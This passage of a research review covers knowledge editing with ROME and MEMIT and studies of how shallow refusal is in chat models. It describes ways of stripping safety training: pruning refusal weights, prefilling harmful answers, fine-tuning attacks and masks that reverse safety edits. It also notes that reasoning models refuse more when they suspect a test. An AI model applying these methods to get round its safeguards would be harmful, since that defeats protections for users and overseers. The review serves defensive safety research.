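Yang and colleagues did not explain why first tokens have such unusual keys or investigate Llama-2-7B's problem with full stops. Massive activations could explain both, but this is an inference from separate studies, none of which tested it.

The best evidence is that the positions match. Llama-2-7B has massive activations on the first token and the first full stop, whereas Mingjie Sun and colleagues found them only on the first token in GPT-2. ROME takes its key from the subject's last token, which in "Call Cobbs, Jr." is a full stop and the first one in the bare prompt. The sample prefixes that Gupta and colleagues list, such as "Therefore, I like.", also end in full stops, so in a prefixed prompt the full stop after "Jr" is no longer the first and should not have a massive activation. The bare key would then come from a token with a massive activation,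 and the averaged key from tokens without one.

The effect of the start token also fits this account. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when Llama-2-7B's input begins with a start token, the first word loses its massive activations but the first full stop keeps them. Edits to this model should therefore be safe when the subject is the first word but not when the subject ends in a full stop, as Yang and colleagues observed.

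A spike would change the key through normalisation, which makes all spike tokens look almost the same, so their keys should be almost the same too. In the layer of GPT-2 XL that ROME edits, the keys of different first tokens were an average of 0.58 from their common centre, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. If this is the reason, ROME's code was using a nearly constant key as if it represented the subject.

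Two observations fit this explanation less well. Mistral-7B also has massive activations on full stops, yet the edits that broke Llama-2-7B did not break it. Mistral's spikes aren't limited to the first full stop, so perhaps its bare and prefixed keys are both unusual and therefore match. Yang and colleagues also found no tight clustering of first-token keys in Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, although all three have spikes. That would make sense if they kept the start token for this measurement, because the first word would then be an ordinary token.

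A direct test would be to measure Llama-2-7B's two spike channels at the full stop in "Call Cobbs, Jr.", with and without a prefix, and then check whether suppressing the spike makes the key without a prefix similar to ordinary keys.

### Where a fact matters and where to edit it

ROME is based on the idea that one should edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J gets right. For each fact, they ran causal tracing and then applied ROME at various layers. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the maximum possible rise.

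Finding a fact in a layer through causal tracing does little to predict whether editing that layer will work. In GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

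ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. Because nearly every edit succeeded, there was also little variation left for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, including how well edits carry over to paraphrases. They also tried four other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

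An edit in one layer may override information that accumulates in others. Suppose five layers each add 2 to the score for "Seattle". If an edit makes a sixth layer add 15 to the score for "Paris", the model will answer "Paris", even though the edit didn't remove the other layers' contributions and the sixth layer never held the original fact.

Successful edits are therefore weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. Wang and Veitch (2025) make this point more generally in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They developed a method for finding the best possible edit at a given location, and showed that the best edits at random locations could change a model's behaviour as effectively as retraining the whole model.

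Causal tracing may still identify a good region to edit on average. Meng and colleagues found that edits to GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers, at the subject's last token, which is roughly the region they had found by tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing results with editing success across the layers of two models that fill in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked well over a much wider range of layers than expected from tracing.

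Tracing is also unstable for a single fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) places the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt is worded. Other ways of choosing the layer seem to produce better edits. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) picks layers using gradients, and after ten edits in a row these layers scored 7.9% better on average than those chosen by causal analysis.

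### Suppressing the old fact

If an edit can work by outweighing the other layers' contributions to the answer, the original fact may still be in the network. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for it by deleting part of the edit. They trained a single mask, a list of positions in the edited matrix to set to zero, on 3,000 edits so that the model would again rank the original answers above the edited ones. They then applied the same mask to 1,700 edits not used in training.

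| Model | Method | Weights zeroed in the edited layer (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0 | 82 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5 | 74 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | ROME | 10.0 | 79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MEMIT | 8.8 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 15.3 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 7.9 | 70 |

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, spreads many edits over several layers. The mask could not have learned the original answers for edits it was not trained on, so the model must have retained those answers. This is good evidence that most of these edits suppress the old fact without erasing it.

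Holmov and colleagues also propose a mechanism. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer contributed 35 times more to the new answer than it had to the original one (4.55 compared with 0.13). Attention in later layers then picked up this signal, while later feed-forward blocks behaved much as before. The mask removed both the signal and the extra attention. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) likewise finds that attention in the middle and late layers contributes most to promoting the new answer.

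Keeping the mask in place during editing lowered ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%. More than a third of the edits still worked, so the paper's description of this mechanism as necessary is too strong.

*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports some evidence that ROME does erase the old fact. After further training on other text, ROME-edited models quickly lost the edited answers, but the probability moved to related words rather than back to the original answer. However, a fact can be recoverable even if it doesn't return on its own. The mask tests recovery directly, so its result should count for more here.

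### Thousands of edits

Keeping a model up to date would take thousands of edits, and small side effects add up. Newer methods limit the directions in which an edit can change the weights. *AlphaEdit* (2024) confines each change to the matrix, Δ, to a null space, which means Δk should be zero for every key k whose value must stay the same. *CrispEdit* (2026) looks for low-curvature directions, in which changing the weights hardly affects a measure of the model's general abilities. According to Barez and colleagues, these two methods have largely reduced the side effects of ROME and MEMIT.

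That seems fair for moderate numbers of edits, but not for very long sequences. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) made 10,000 edits one at a time, while earlier work had typically stopped at 1,000 to 5,000. With AlphaEdit, a Llama model's scores for learning new facts, generalising them and preserving other facts all fell to zero. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that every method it tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eventually declined, though at different points.

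The damage from repeated edits seems to come more from the way successive updates build up than from the number of facts. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that a model can absorb 10,000 edits if the method computes them together as one batch. It also gives a procedure for making edits one by one that produces exactly the same weights as the batch. In ROME, updates can interfere with each other because C protects keys from Wikipedia text but not keys from earlier edits, so a later edit can disturb those.

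Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link the decline to a matrix's dominant singular directions, along which it amplifies its input most. Repeated edits gradually disrupted these directions as the model's abilities declined. Protecting the directions preserved much of the model's ability, even in runs of up to 20,000 edits. As with the super weight, this shows that the model needs these directions, but it doesn't show that the model's abilities are stored in them.

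Common tests also make edits look more successful than they are. Many studies use teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it predicts the next one. Suppose the new answer has four tokens and the edited model gets only the first one wrong. Teacher forcing supplies the correct first token, so the model scores three out of four. A user would see an answer that starts wrong and probably continues wrong. When *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) let models generate answers normally, every method did worse, and the weaker ones lost the most. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that methods that make large changes to the weights can do well under teacher forcing and still degrade substantially in normal use.

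### Edits as safety patches

A developer might want to use an edit as a quick safety fix. For example, if a model tells people that two cleaning products are safe to mix, an edit could change "safe" to "toxic" without retraining. Research on such uses is still early. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements, while *CrispEdit* mentions removing harmful outputs only as future work.

Evidence from factual edits suggests such a patch would be narrow. It might correct the answer to the direct question but still fail when someone asks what to add to bleach to make it stronger, because edits often don't carry over to related facts. Unusual prompts can also bring back the old answer. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) traces this partly to attention heads in later layers that carry the original knowledge to the end of the prompt. Correcting a confidently held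 error is harder still. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* found that every method it tested did worse as the required edit grew.

An edit may also fade. In the fine-tuning study, edited answers faded faster than facts the model had learned in its original training, even though the edited answers started with a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the original facts. A high probability just after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit will last.

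In an open-weight model, someone could remove the patch on purpose. A ROME edit leaves a rank-one trace, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer. An attacker could then train a mask on their own edits to other facts and use it to reverse the patch, without knowing what the patch had changed. Holmov and colleagues tested only ROME and MEMIT, so edits made with newer methods might be harder to reverse. They also suggest using the mask to protect a model against malicious edits, such as ones that insert false information. But 38% of ROME edits still succeeded with the mask in place, and an attacker who has the weights could remove the mask.

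These weaknesses matter less when a company hosts the model and keeps the weights private. The company could use an edit as a stopgap until the next round of training, provided it checks the model's perplexity afterwards and tests the edit on freely written answers to many versions of the question.

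## Refusal in Llama-2-Chat and the claim that safety is shallow

Developers mostly make models safe through training. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, will often answer a harmful request. Further training on example answers and human ratings turns it into an aligned model, which usually refuses. Meta released Llama-2-Chat in 2023 after extensive safety training. Much of the research on refusal uses this model because anyone can download both it and its base model.

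Several of these studies conclude that safety training is shallow, but the word has different meanings across them. It can mean that refusal depends on a small share of a model's weights, that training changed only the first few tokens of the model's answers, that one direction in the residual stream controls whether the model refuses, or that a little more training is enough to undo refusal. None of these implies the others. For example, a model could rely on very few weights to refuse and still be able to break off a harmful answer halfway through.

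### Few weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-Chat that matter for refusing but not for following ordinary instructions. They removed these weights, then tested the model on 100 harmful requests and six standard tests of general ability. They also tried removing ranks, meaning a few of the rank-one matrices that add up to each weight matrix. Each rank-one matrix adds to the layer's output along a single direction.

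| Removed from Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful requests not refused (%) | Average accuracy, six tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 58 |
| 0.86% of weights | 6 | 58 |
| 2.10% of weights | 70 | 53 |
| 2.41% of weights | 92 | 51 |
| At most 6 of 4,096 ranks per matrix | 71 | 58 |

Removing 2 to 3% of the weights ended most refusals and lowered the average score on six tests of general ability from 58% to 51%. The paper describes this loss as mild, but random guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model lost about a third of its margin over guessing. Removing ranks left general ability almost unchanged, so it is better evidence that refusal can be separated from general ability. But it also slightly changes nearly all the weights, because a rank-one matrix usually has a nonzero value in every position. The result therefore shows that refusal depends on few directions within each matrix, but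 it doesn't show that refusal depends on few weights.

The 3% figure covers only the weights that refusal needs and other tasks mostly don't. Refusal needs a much larger share than that. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for refusal, including those that other tasks use, the refusals disappeared but accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important rank lowered it to 38%. A model has to understand a request before it can recognise it as harmful, so refusal depends heavily on general ability.

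The test counts a request as "not refused" if the response lacks standard refusal phrases, so a damaged model that rambles or gives a useless answer counts as having complied. The figures are reliable evidence that refusals stopped, but they may overstate how much harmful help the model gave.

Testing a weakened model only with direct requests can also make it look safer than it is. Llama-2-13B-Chat originally resisted all the adversarial suffixes (strings optimised to make a model comply) in the test. After Wei and colleagues removed 0.66% of its weights, it still refused 70% of direct requests but only 18% of those with a suffix.

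Information about whether a request is harmful seems to be spread much more widely through the model than the weights that only refusal needs. Wei and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model. About half of the classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless instructions with more than 95% accuracy, and the worst was 78% accurate. The classifiers may have relied partly on style, because the two kinds of instruction came from different collections. Still, removing the heads with the best classifiers was a poor way to end refusals, which suggests that a head can carry information about harm without being what makes the model refuse.

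*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) tested whether a small set of neurons is sufficient to restore refusal. The study copied neuron activations into models trained to follow instructions from versions of those models with further safety training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total in three models, recovered over 90% of the improvement in safety. Random sets of the same size did significantly worse.

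More recently, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* that the location of these parts depends on the model's design. In dense models, many of the weights that matter most for safety are in the middle layers, in feed-forward blocks and in the attention matrices that determine what a head copies. In mixture-of-experts models, they shift to feed-forward blocks in late layers. In the same paper, training only 1% of the weights in unaligned models for 100 steps more than halved the success rate of attacks.

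These results support the claim that a small set of weights can switch refusal on or off. They are weaker evidence that safety is unusually shallow, because small changes can teach a model other things too. For example, a small LoRA correction made OLMo-1B better at school science, but few people would conclude that its knowledge of science is shallow.

### Freezing the important weights

If refusal is fragile because it depends on few weights, protecting those weights should make it sturdier. Wei and colleagues tested this by freezing the weights that mattered most for refusal while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Even harmless data like this can weaken refusals, so they measured how many harmful requests the model no longer refused.

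| Share of all weights frozen (%) | After 10 examples (%) | After 50 examples (%) | After 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19 | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48 | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67 | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing two thirds of the model prevented more than half of the damage from ten examples, but almost none of the damage from 100. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may create new routes around the frozen weights, like the parallel route in the toy network. The frozen weights may also have received different inputs because training had changed the layers before them. Either way, the weights were necessary for refusal in the finished model, but freezing them was not enough to preserve it.

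The paper suggests that the sparsity of these weights may explain why fine-tuning undoes safety so easily. If sparsity were the main reason, freezing the weights should have helped much more than it did, so the sparsity of refusal in Llama-2-Chat doesn't seem to explain why it is so easily undone.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about freezing. They hypothesize that safety training teaches an otherwise unsafe model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and that a few components are enough to make this choice. They sort a model's units (whole neurons, not single weights) into four groups: those critical for safety, those critical for general usefulness, "complex" units that serve both, and redundant ones. Only 1.3 to 1.4% of units were in the safety-critical group.

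In the paper, freezing specific neurons slowed the loss of safety during fine-tuning but didn't stop it. This result is more modest than Li's claim, quoted in the NC State press release *Researchers Pioneer New Technique to Stop LLMs from Giving Users Unsafe Responses*, that freezing these neurons lets a model keep its original safety characteristics while it adapts to new tasks.

The two teams tested freezing against very different amounts of damage, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether it works. Both fine-tuned on ordinary data, including Alpaca. With nothing frozen, Li and Kim's fine-tuned model complied with 5.3% of harmful requests, while Wei and colleagues' model failed to refuse 94%. The number of frozen units doesn't explain the disagreement, since Li and Kim's broadest version froze all the complex units, about 70% of the total. Freezing appears to help against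 mild, accidental weakening of refusal and to fail against heavier fine-tuning.

Neither freezing test covers training on harmful examples. Freezing also depends on whoever runs the training wanting the model to stay safe. A company that fine-tunes its model for customers can require freezing, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave every weight unfrozen. The same applies to a protective method from Qi, Wu and colleagues, which kept the loss of safety within 1% over 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training.

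### The first few tokens

A different kind of shallowness concerns the text a model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with their base models one token at a time. They paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers, gave both models an instruction and the first part of its answer, and compared their predictions for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

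D = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability the aligned model gives token v, q(v) is the probability the base model gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the predictions are identical, D is zero. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins an answer. If the aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, and the base model 0.10 and 0.90, D is 2.05. If the aligned model later gives 0.50 and 0.50, and the base model 0.45 and 0.55, D is only 0.005.

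In both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model continued it much as the base model would have.

A base model can also appear safe when its responses are made to start like a refusal. Base Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary writing that text beginning with an apology normally continues as a refusal. Safety training could therefore succeed on standard tests by teaching little more than an opening phrase. Consistent with this, 96.1% of Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses to these instructions began with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

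The usual training methods give a model little reason to learn more than this. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the model will rarely give the answer, but once it has produced the first token, it will complete the answer 90% of the time. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Training on ratings uses the model's own responses, which soon stop starting with harmful content. So neither method does much to lower the second probability.

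The divergence pattern alone is fairly weak evidence that safety is shallow. Any choice between two kinds of answer will show up mainly where the answers first differ, however much computation went into the choice. If training taught a model to reply in French, much of the difference between the original and trained models would probably appear at the first word, because both would continue in French once given a French first word.

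The aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, often failed to return to refusing once a harmful answer had been started for it. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. The gradients and the changes in prediction were largest at the first few tokens of the response, which helps explain why so little training was needed.

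### Training refusal to go deeper

Qi and colleagues then tried to teach Llama-2-7B-Chat to recover after starting a harmful answer. They fine-tuned it on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's original answers to preserve its other abilities.

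| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Changed sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The model's answers to ordinary requests beat those of an older reference model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%. Its divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. So the divergence was concentrated in the opening tokens because of the training data, and a small amount of different data can change that.

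The model retrained for deeper refusal lost less of its safety when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmless data, but training on harmful examples could still break that safety. Two of the meanings of "shallow" are therefore distinct, because a model can learn to refuse at many points in an answer and still be easy to retrain.

Their other remedy protects the opening tokens while someone fine-tunes the model. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the training answers. The modified method multiplies each token's gradient by

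w = 2σ(β log(p_old / p_new))

where p_old is the token's probability in the original aligned model, p_new is its current probability, σ is the sigmoid function, and β sets how strictly the method limits change. At first the two probabilities are equal, so w is 1 and training proceeds normally. Suppose training has made a token 7.4 times as likely as before. With β at 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, w falls to 0.04 and the token has almost no further influence. With β at 0.1, the value from the sixth token onwards, w is still 0.90. The first token has an intermediate value of 0.5.

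After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 4.6% of the time with this method and 88.9% with ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. After training designed to make it perfectly obedient, Llama-2 gave harmful responses 8.1% of the time with the method and 79.5% without it. The models still learned most harmless tasks about as well, though Llama-2's accuracy on school maths problems was 37.4% with the method and 41.7% without it.

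Freezing two thirds of the weights barely slowed the damage from 100 harmless examples, while limiting changes to five output tokens prevented most of the damage from 100 harmful ones. The tests weren't identical, but this suggests that it is more effective to preserve a behaviour directly than to freeze the weights that currently produce it. Both methods only work if whoever controls the training chooses to use them. Developers try to remove that limit by training safeguards to resist tampering.

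Li and Kim's hypothesis fits these results on tokens better than it fits the idea that freezing protects safety. In the NC State release, they describe the model as deciding whether to answer or refuse at the beginning of a response, and Li calls for methods that let models reconsider throughout. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) attributes the weakness to training that leaves the model to learn this safety judgement implicitly, and proposes giving it an explicit signal.

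### A direction for refusal, but no separate subspace

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues argued that whether a chat model refuses depends largely on one direction in its residual stream. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that even single neurons can control refusal in several models.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) seem to find the opposite in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They studied whether safety in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights occupies a subspace (a set of directions) that other abilities don't use. If it did, a developer could let customers fine-tune a model and then filter out any change along those directions.

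They took the difference between an aligned model's weights and its base model's weights, and extracted the directions in which safety training had changed the model most. They then fine-tuned aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each resulting weight change that lay along these directions. This part improved the maths and made the harmful model more harmful, and both effects were larger than those of an equally large change in random directions. Any change along the extracted directions therefore seems to have a large effect on behaviour.

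They also tested the filter itself. They trained models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change from training that lay along the main alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did maths accuracy. The filter lowered maths accuracy more than removing random directions did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

Comparing the changes with each other gave a similar result. The changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from maths training than with those from alignment. If safety had its own subspace, the reverse should be true, because safety training and harmful training would both act mainly within it, in opposite ways. In models that Ponkshe and colleagues had trained specifically for safety, the safety changes overlapped most with the changes from maths.

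They report a similar result for activations. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with those from harmless maths prompts. They conclude from this that the activations have no distinct region for safety either.

That conclusion is too strong, because the overlap score can miss a single important direction. The score is 1 when two subspaces are identical and 0 when they share nothing. If harmful and harmless prompts each use 100 directions and share 99 of them, the score is 0.99, even if the one remaining direction determines whether the model refuses. The score is also computed from the directions along which activations are largest, and these may have little to do with safety, as massive activations show.

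So a refusal direction and heavily overlapping subspaces can exist in the same model. The direction is a simple signal that controls the final choice to refuse. Ponkshe and colleagues show that fine-tuning can change this choice through directions that also serve useful learning, so filtering the directions they tested won't protect it. Their finding agrees with the results from freezing and doesn't contradict those from removing ranks from Llama-2-Chat, because removing part of a finished model doesn't test which directions later training will use.

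*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, similarly concludes that localised refusal components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but don't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top of the model.

### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested how much of alignment a very simple change could reproduce. They trained base Llama-2 to imitate Llama-2-Chat by changing only its final matrix, which turns the last vector in the residual stream into scores for possible next tokens. Because the transformer layers stayed the same, this could change which words the model was likely to produce, but not how it combined information from different parts of a text.

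| Llama-2-7B version | Harmful requests answered (%) | Maths accuracy (%) | Truthful, informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66 | 3.7 | 34 |
| Base model with new output layer | 0 | 14.0 | 66 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0 | 23.0 | 68 |

The new output layer reproduced all the measured gains in safety. Across the 7B and 13B models, it reproduced 58% of the gain in maths and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. In a problem about a bakery order, the model with the new layer set out its working properly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. Llama-2-Chat got the correct total of $694. The paper concludes that much but not all of alignment is superficial, especially for safety.

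The new output layer made the model refuse selectively, so the base model's last vector must already have distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, at least on these tests. In another comparison, adding a few worked examples to the prompt lowered the base model's rate of harmful answers from 66% to 7% without any training. Safety training therefore seems to have mainly taught Llama-2 a new response to requests it could already recognize as harmful.

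This is another meaning of "shallow", distinct from "few weights". The output matrix of Llama-2-7B has about 131 million entries, around 2% of the model's weights. The safety test used direct requests, which are the easiest to refuse. Because the new layer reproduced most of the divergence at the start of answers but less of it later, it might copy Llama-2-Chat's vulnerability to harmful openings along with its refusals. Running Qi and colleagues' attacks on the modified model would test this.

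### Models that reason about safety

These results come mostly from chat models that start answering immediately. Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning first, and some learn to use it to check whether a request is safe. In those models, refusal can be determined during the reasoning, before the answer begins.

*RAPO* (2026) describes how a reasoning model's safety can depend on judgements it writes before answering, such as that a request involves making a weapon and is harmful. The model then bases its answer partly on these judgements, much as it would on an instruction in the prompt. This protection tends to fail when the request is complex and the reasoning is long but contains few such judgements. Refusal would then depend on a few sentences in the reasoning instead of the opening words of the answer, so it would still be shallow and might be just as fragile.

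Longer reasoning doesn't ensure that a model has learned the right distinction either. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that safety training can lead a model to rely on surface cues, such as words that often appear in harmful requests, because they are easier to learn than the intent behind a request. Once these cues predict the right response to nearly every training example, there is too little error left for the model to learn much else.

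The evidence on whether refusal depends on reasoning ability is mixed. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) switched off the attention heads most important for reasoning, and reasoning got much worse while safety performance stayed stable. It concludes that current alignment is superficial because refusal doesn't draw on deep reasoning. But it also notes that its safety task was much easier than its reasoning task. A damaged model may keep an easy ability while losing a hard one, as OLMo-7B did after losing two super weights.

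*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) cites work by Yan and colleagues in which disabling safety-critical neurons made models less safe and also worse at reasoning. The paper proposes that the directions for correct reasoning and for refusal partly oppose each other, so training that improves one can weaken the other. If so, safety may be harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models than Wei and colleagues found it to be in Llama-2-Chat.

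The most detailed evidence comes from Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*. Reasoning models sometimes write that a request looks like a test, and they tend to refuse more often when they do. Feng and colleagues found neurons whose activity changes when QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, makes these remarks. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average values from the rest of the model's reasoning. The share of responses that mentioned a test was between 12.6% and 51.8% before the intervention and at most 1.4% after it, across QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, OLMo 3.

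QwQ also refused less often, even in responses that never mentioned a test. Its written remarks about tests explained only 4 to 10% of the drop, so the drop doesn't show that QwQ had been refusing because it thought someone was testing it. The neurons' down-projection weights write partly along the refusal direction, so the intervention had weakened refusal directly. When Feng and colleagues left that component in place, about half of the lost refusals returned, while remarks about tests remained rare.

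Because test awareness and refusal share neurons, a researcher who removes signs of test awareness to get a more realistic safety test could make the model look less safe than it is. The effect on refusal also shows that a set of neurons can matter for refusal without being specific to it. QwQ's accuracy on general ability tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the overlap.

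Later training can change these neurons considerably. In OLMo 3, remarks about tests were about as common after training on preferences as after training on example answers. They became much more common after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and more neurons were involved. A map of the weights that matter for refusal may therefore go out of date while a model is still being developed, and Llama-2-Chat's map is a poor guide to where those weights are in a reasoning model.

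The ease of undoing refusal is probably the finding that carries over best to reasoning models, because it depends less on where refusal occurs in the network or the text. Fine-tuning can change any behaviour the weights produce, including the habit of considering safety first. The finding about opening tokens carries over least directly. A comparable test would give a reasoning model a partly unsafe chain of reasoning, then measure how often it corrects itself before answering and how quickly fine-tuning on harmless data removes that ability.

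## Weights that support harmful responses

A chat model that answers harmful requests after someone deletes the weights behind its refusals must already have been able to write those answers. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights this ability depends on. When they deleted a tiny share of the weights in the chat models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B, the models produced far fewer harmful answers, even under attacks that get past refusal.

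### Scoring the weights

For each model, Orgad and colleagues made a version with its refusals removed and had it answer 412 harmful requests. They then scored every weight in the original model by its effect on the probability of those answers. The loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the answer. The score is

s = w × ∂L/∂w

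where w is the weight and ∂L/∂w is its gradient. Zeroing the weight changes it by −w, so the loss changes by roughly −s. If the score is negative, deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely.

Suppose a model is choosing between a harmful word and a harmless one, and the harmful word leads by z = 2w1 + w2. If w1 is 0.5 and w2 is −0.2, the lead is 0.8. The loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which is about 0.37 here.

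| Weight | Gradient | Score | Estimated change in loss if zeroed | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = 0.5 | −0.62 | −0.31 | +0.31 | +0.43 |
| w2 = −0.2 | −0.31 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

The first weight supports the harmful word and the second suppresses it. The estimate for the first is too low because the loss gets steeper as the weight shrinks. Such errors can be much larger in a real network, and rankings by gradient missed the critical neurons that Qin and colleagues found, so the score may overlook some important weights.

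Writing a harmful answer takes grammar and general knowledge, so many of the weights with strongly negative scores also support ordinary text. To exclude these weights, Orgad and colleagues scored the weights again on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, and protected those with the largest absolute scores, because a strong influence on ordinary answers in either direction is a reason to leave a weight alone.

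The researchers deleted about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model's weights. In a model with eight billion weights, 0.001% is 80,000. For Llama, they had started with the top 0.004% of weights by harm score, which implies that most of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers also mattered for ordinary ones.

### What the models lost

An automated grader scored the answers from 0 (a refusal or a harmless response) to 1 (a detailed harmful one). The first row of the table shows the scores when the researchers supplied the first few words of a harmful answer, an attack that usually gets past refusal.

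| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after | Qwen2.5-14B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness score | 0.55 → 0.04 | 0.17 → 0.00 |
| Trivia accuracy (%) | 68 → 64 | 69 → 65 |
| Average accuracy on reasoning tests (%) | 63 → 58 | 66 → 62 |
| Perplexity | 6.8 → 7.1 | 5.2 → 5.6 |

In Qwen2.5-32B, pruning lowered the harmfulness score by 94% and trivia accuracy by no more than five points. The loss in general ability was modest but not negligible. On the reasoning tests, Llama's margin over random guessing shrank by about a fifth.

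Pruning also protected the models against several attacks that Orgad and colleagues had not used to choose the weights.

| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt containing 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

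The protection was weaker against the hardest attack, which removed the refusal weights and also supplied the start of a harmful answer. On the requests used for tuning, the best settings reduced harmfulness under this attack by 82 to 95% while lowering trivia accuracy by at most five points. On requests from a different collection, two of the three models kept a large part of their ability to write harmful answers. Llama's harmfulness score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46. The pruned Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.13.

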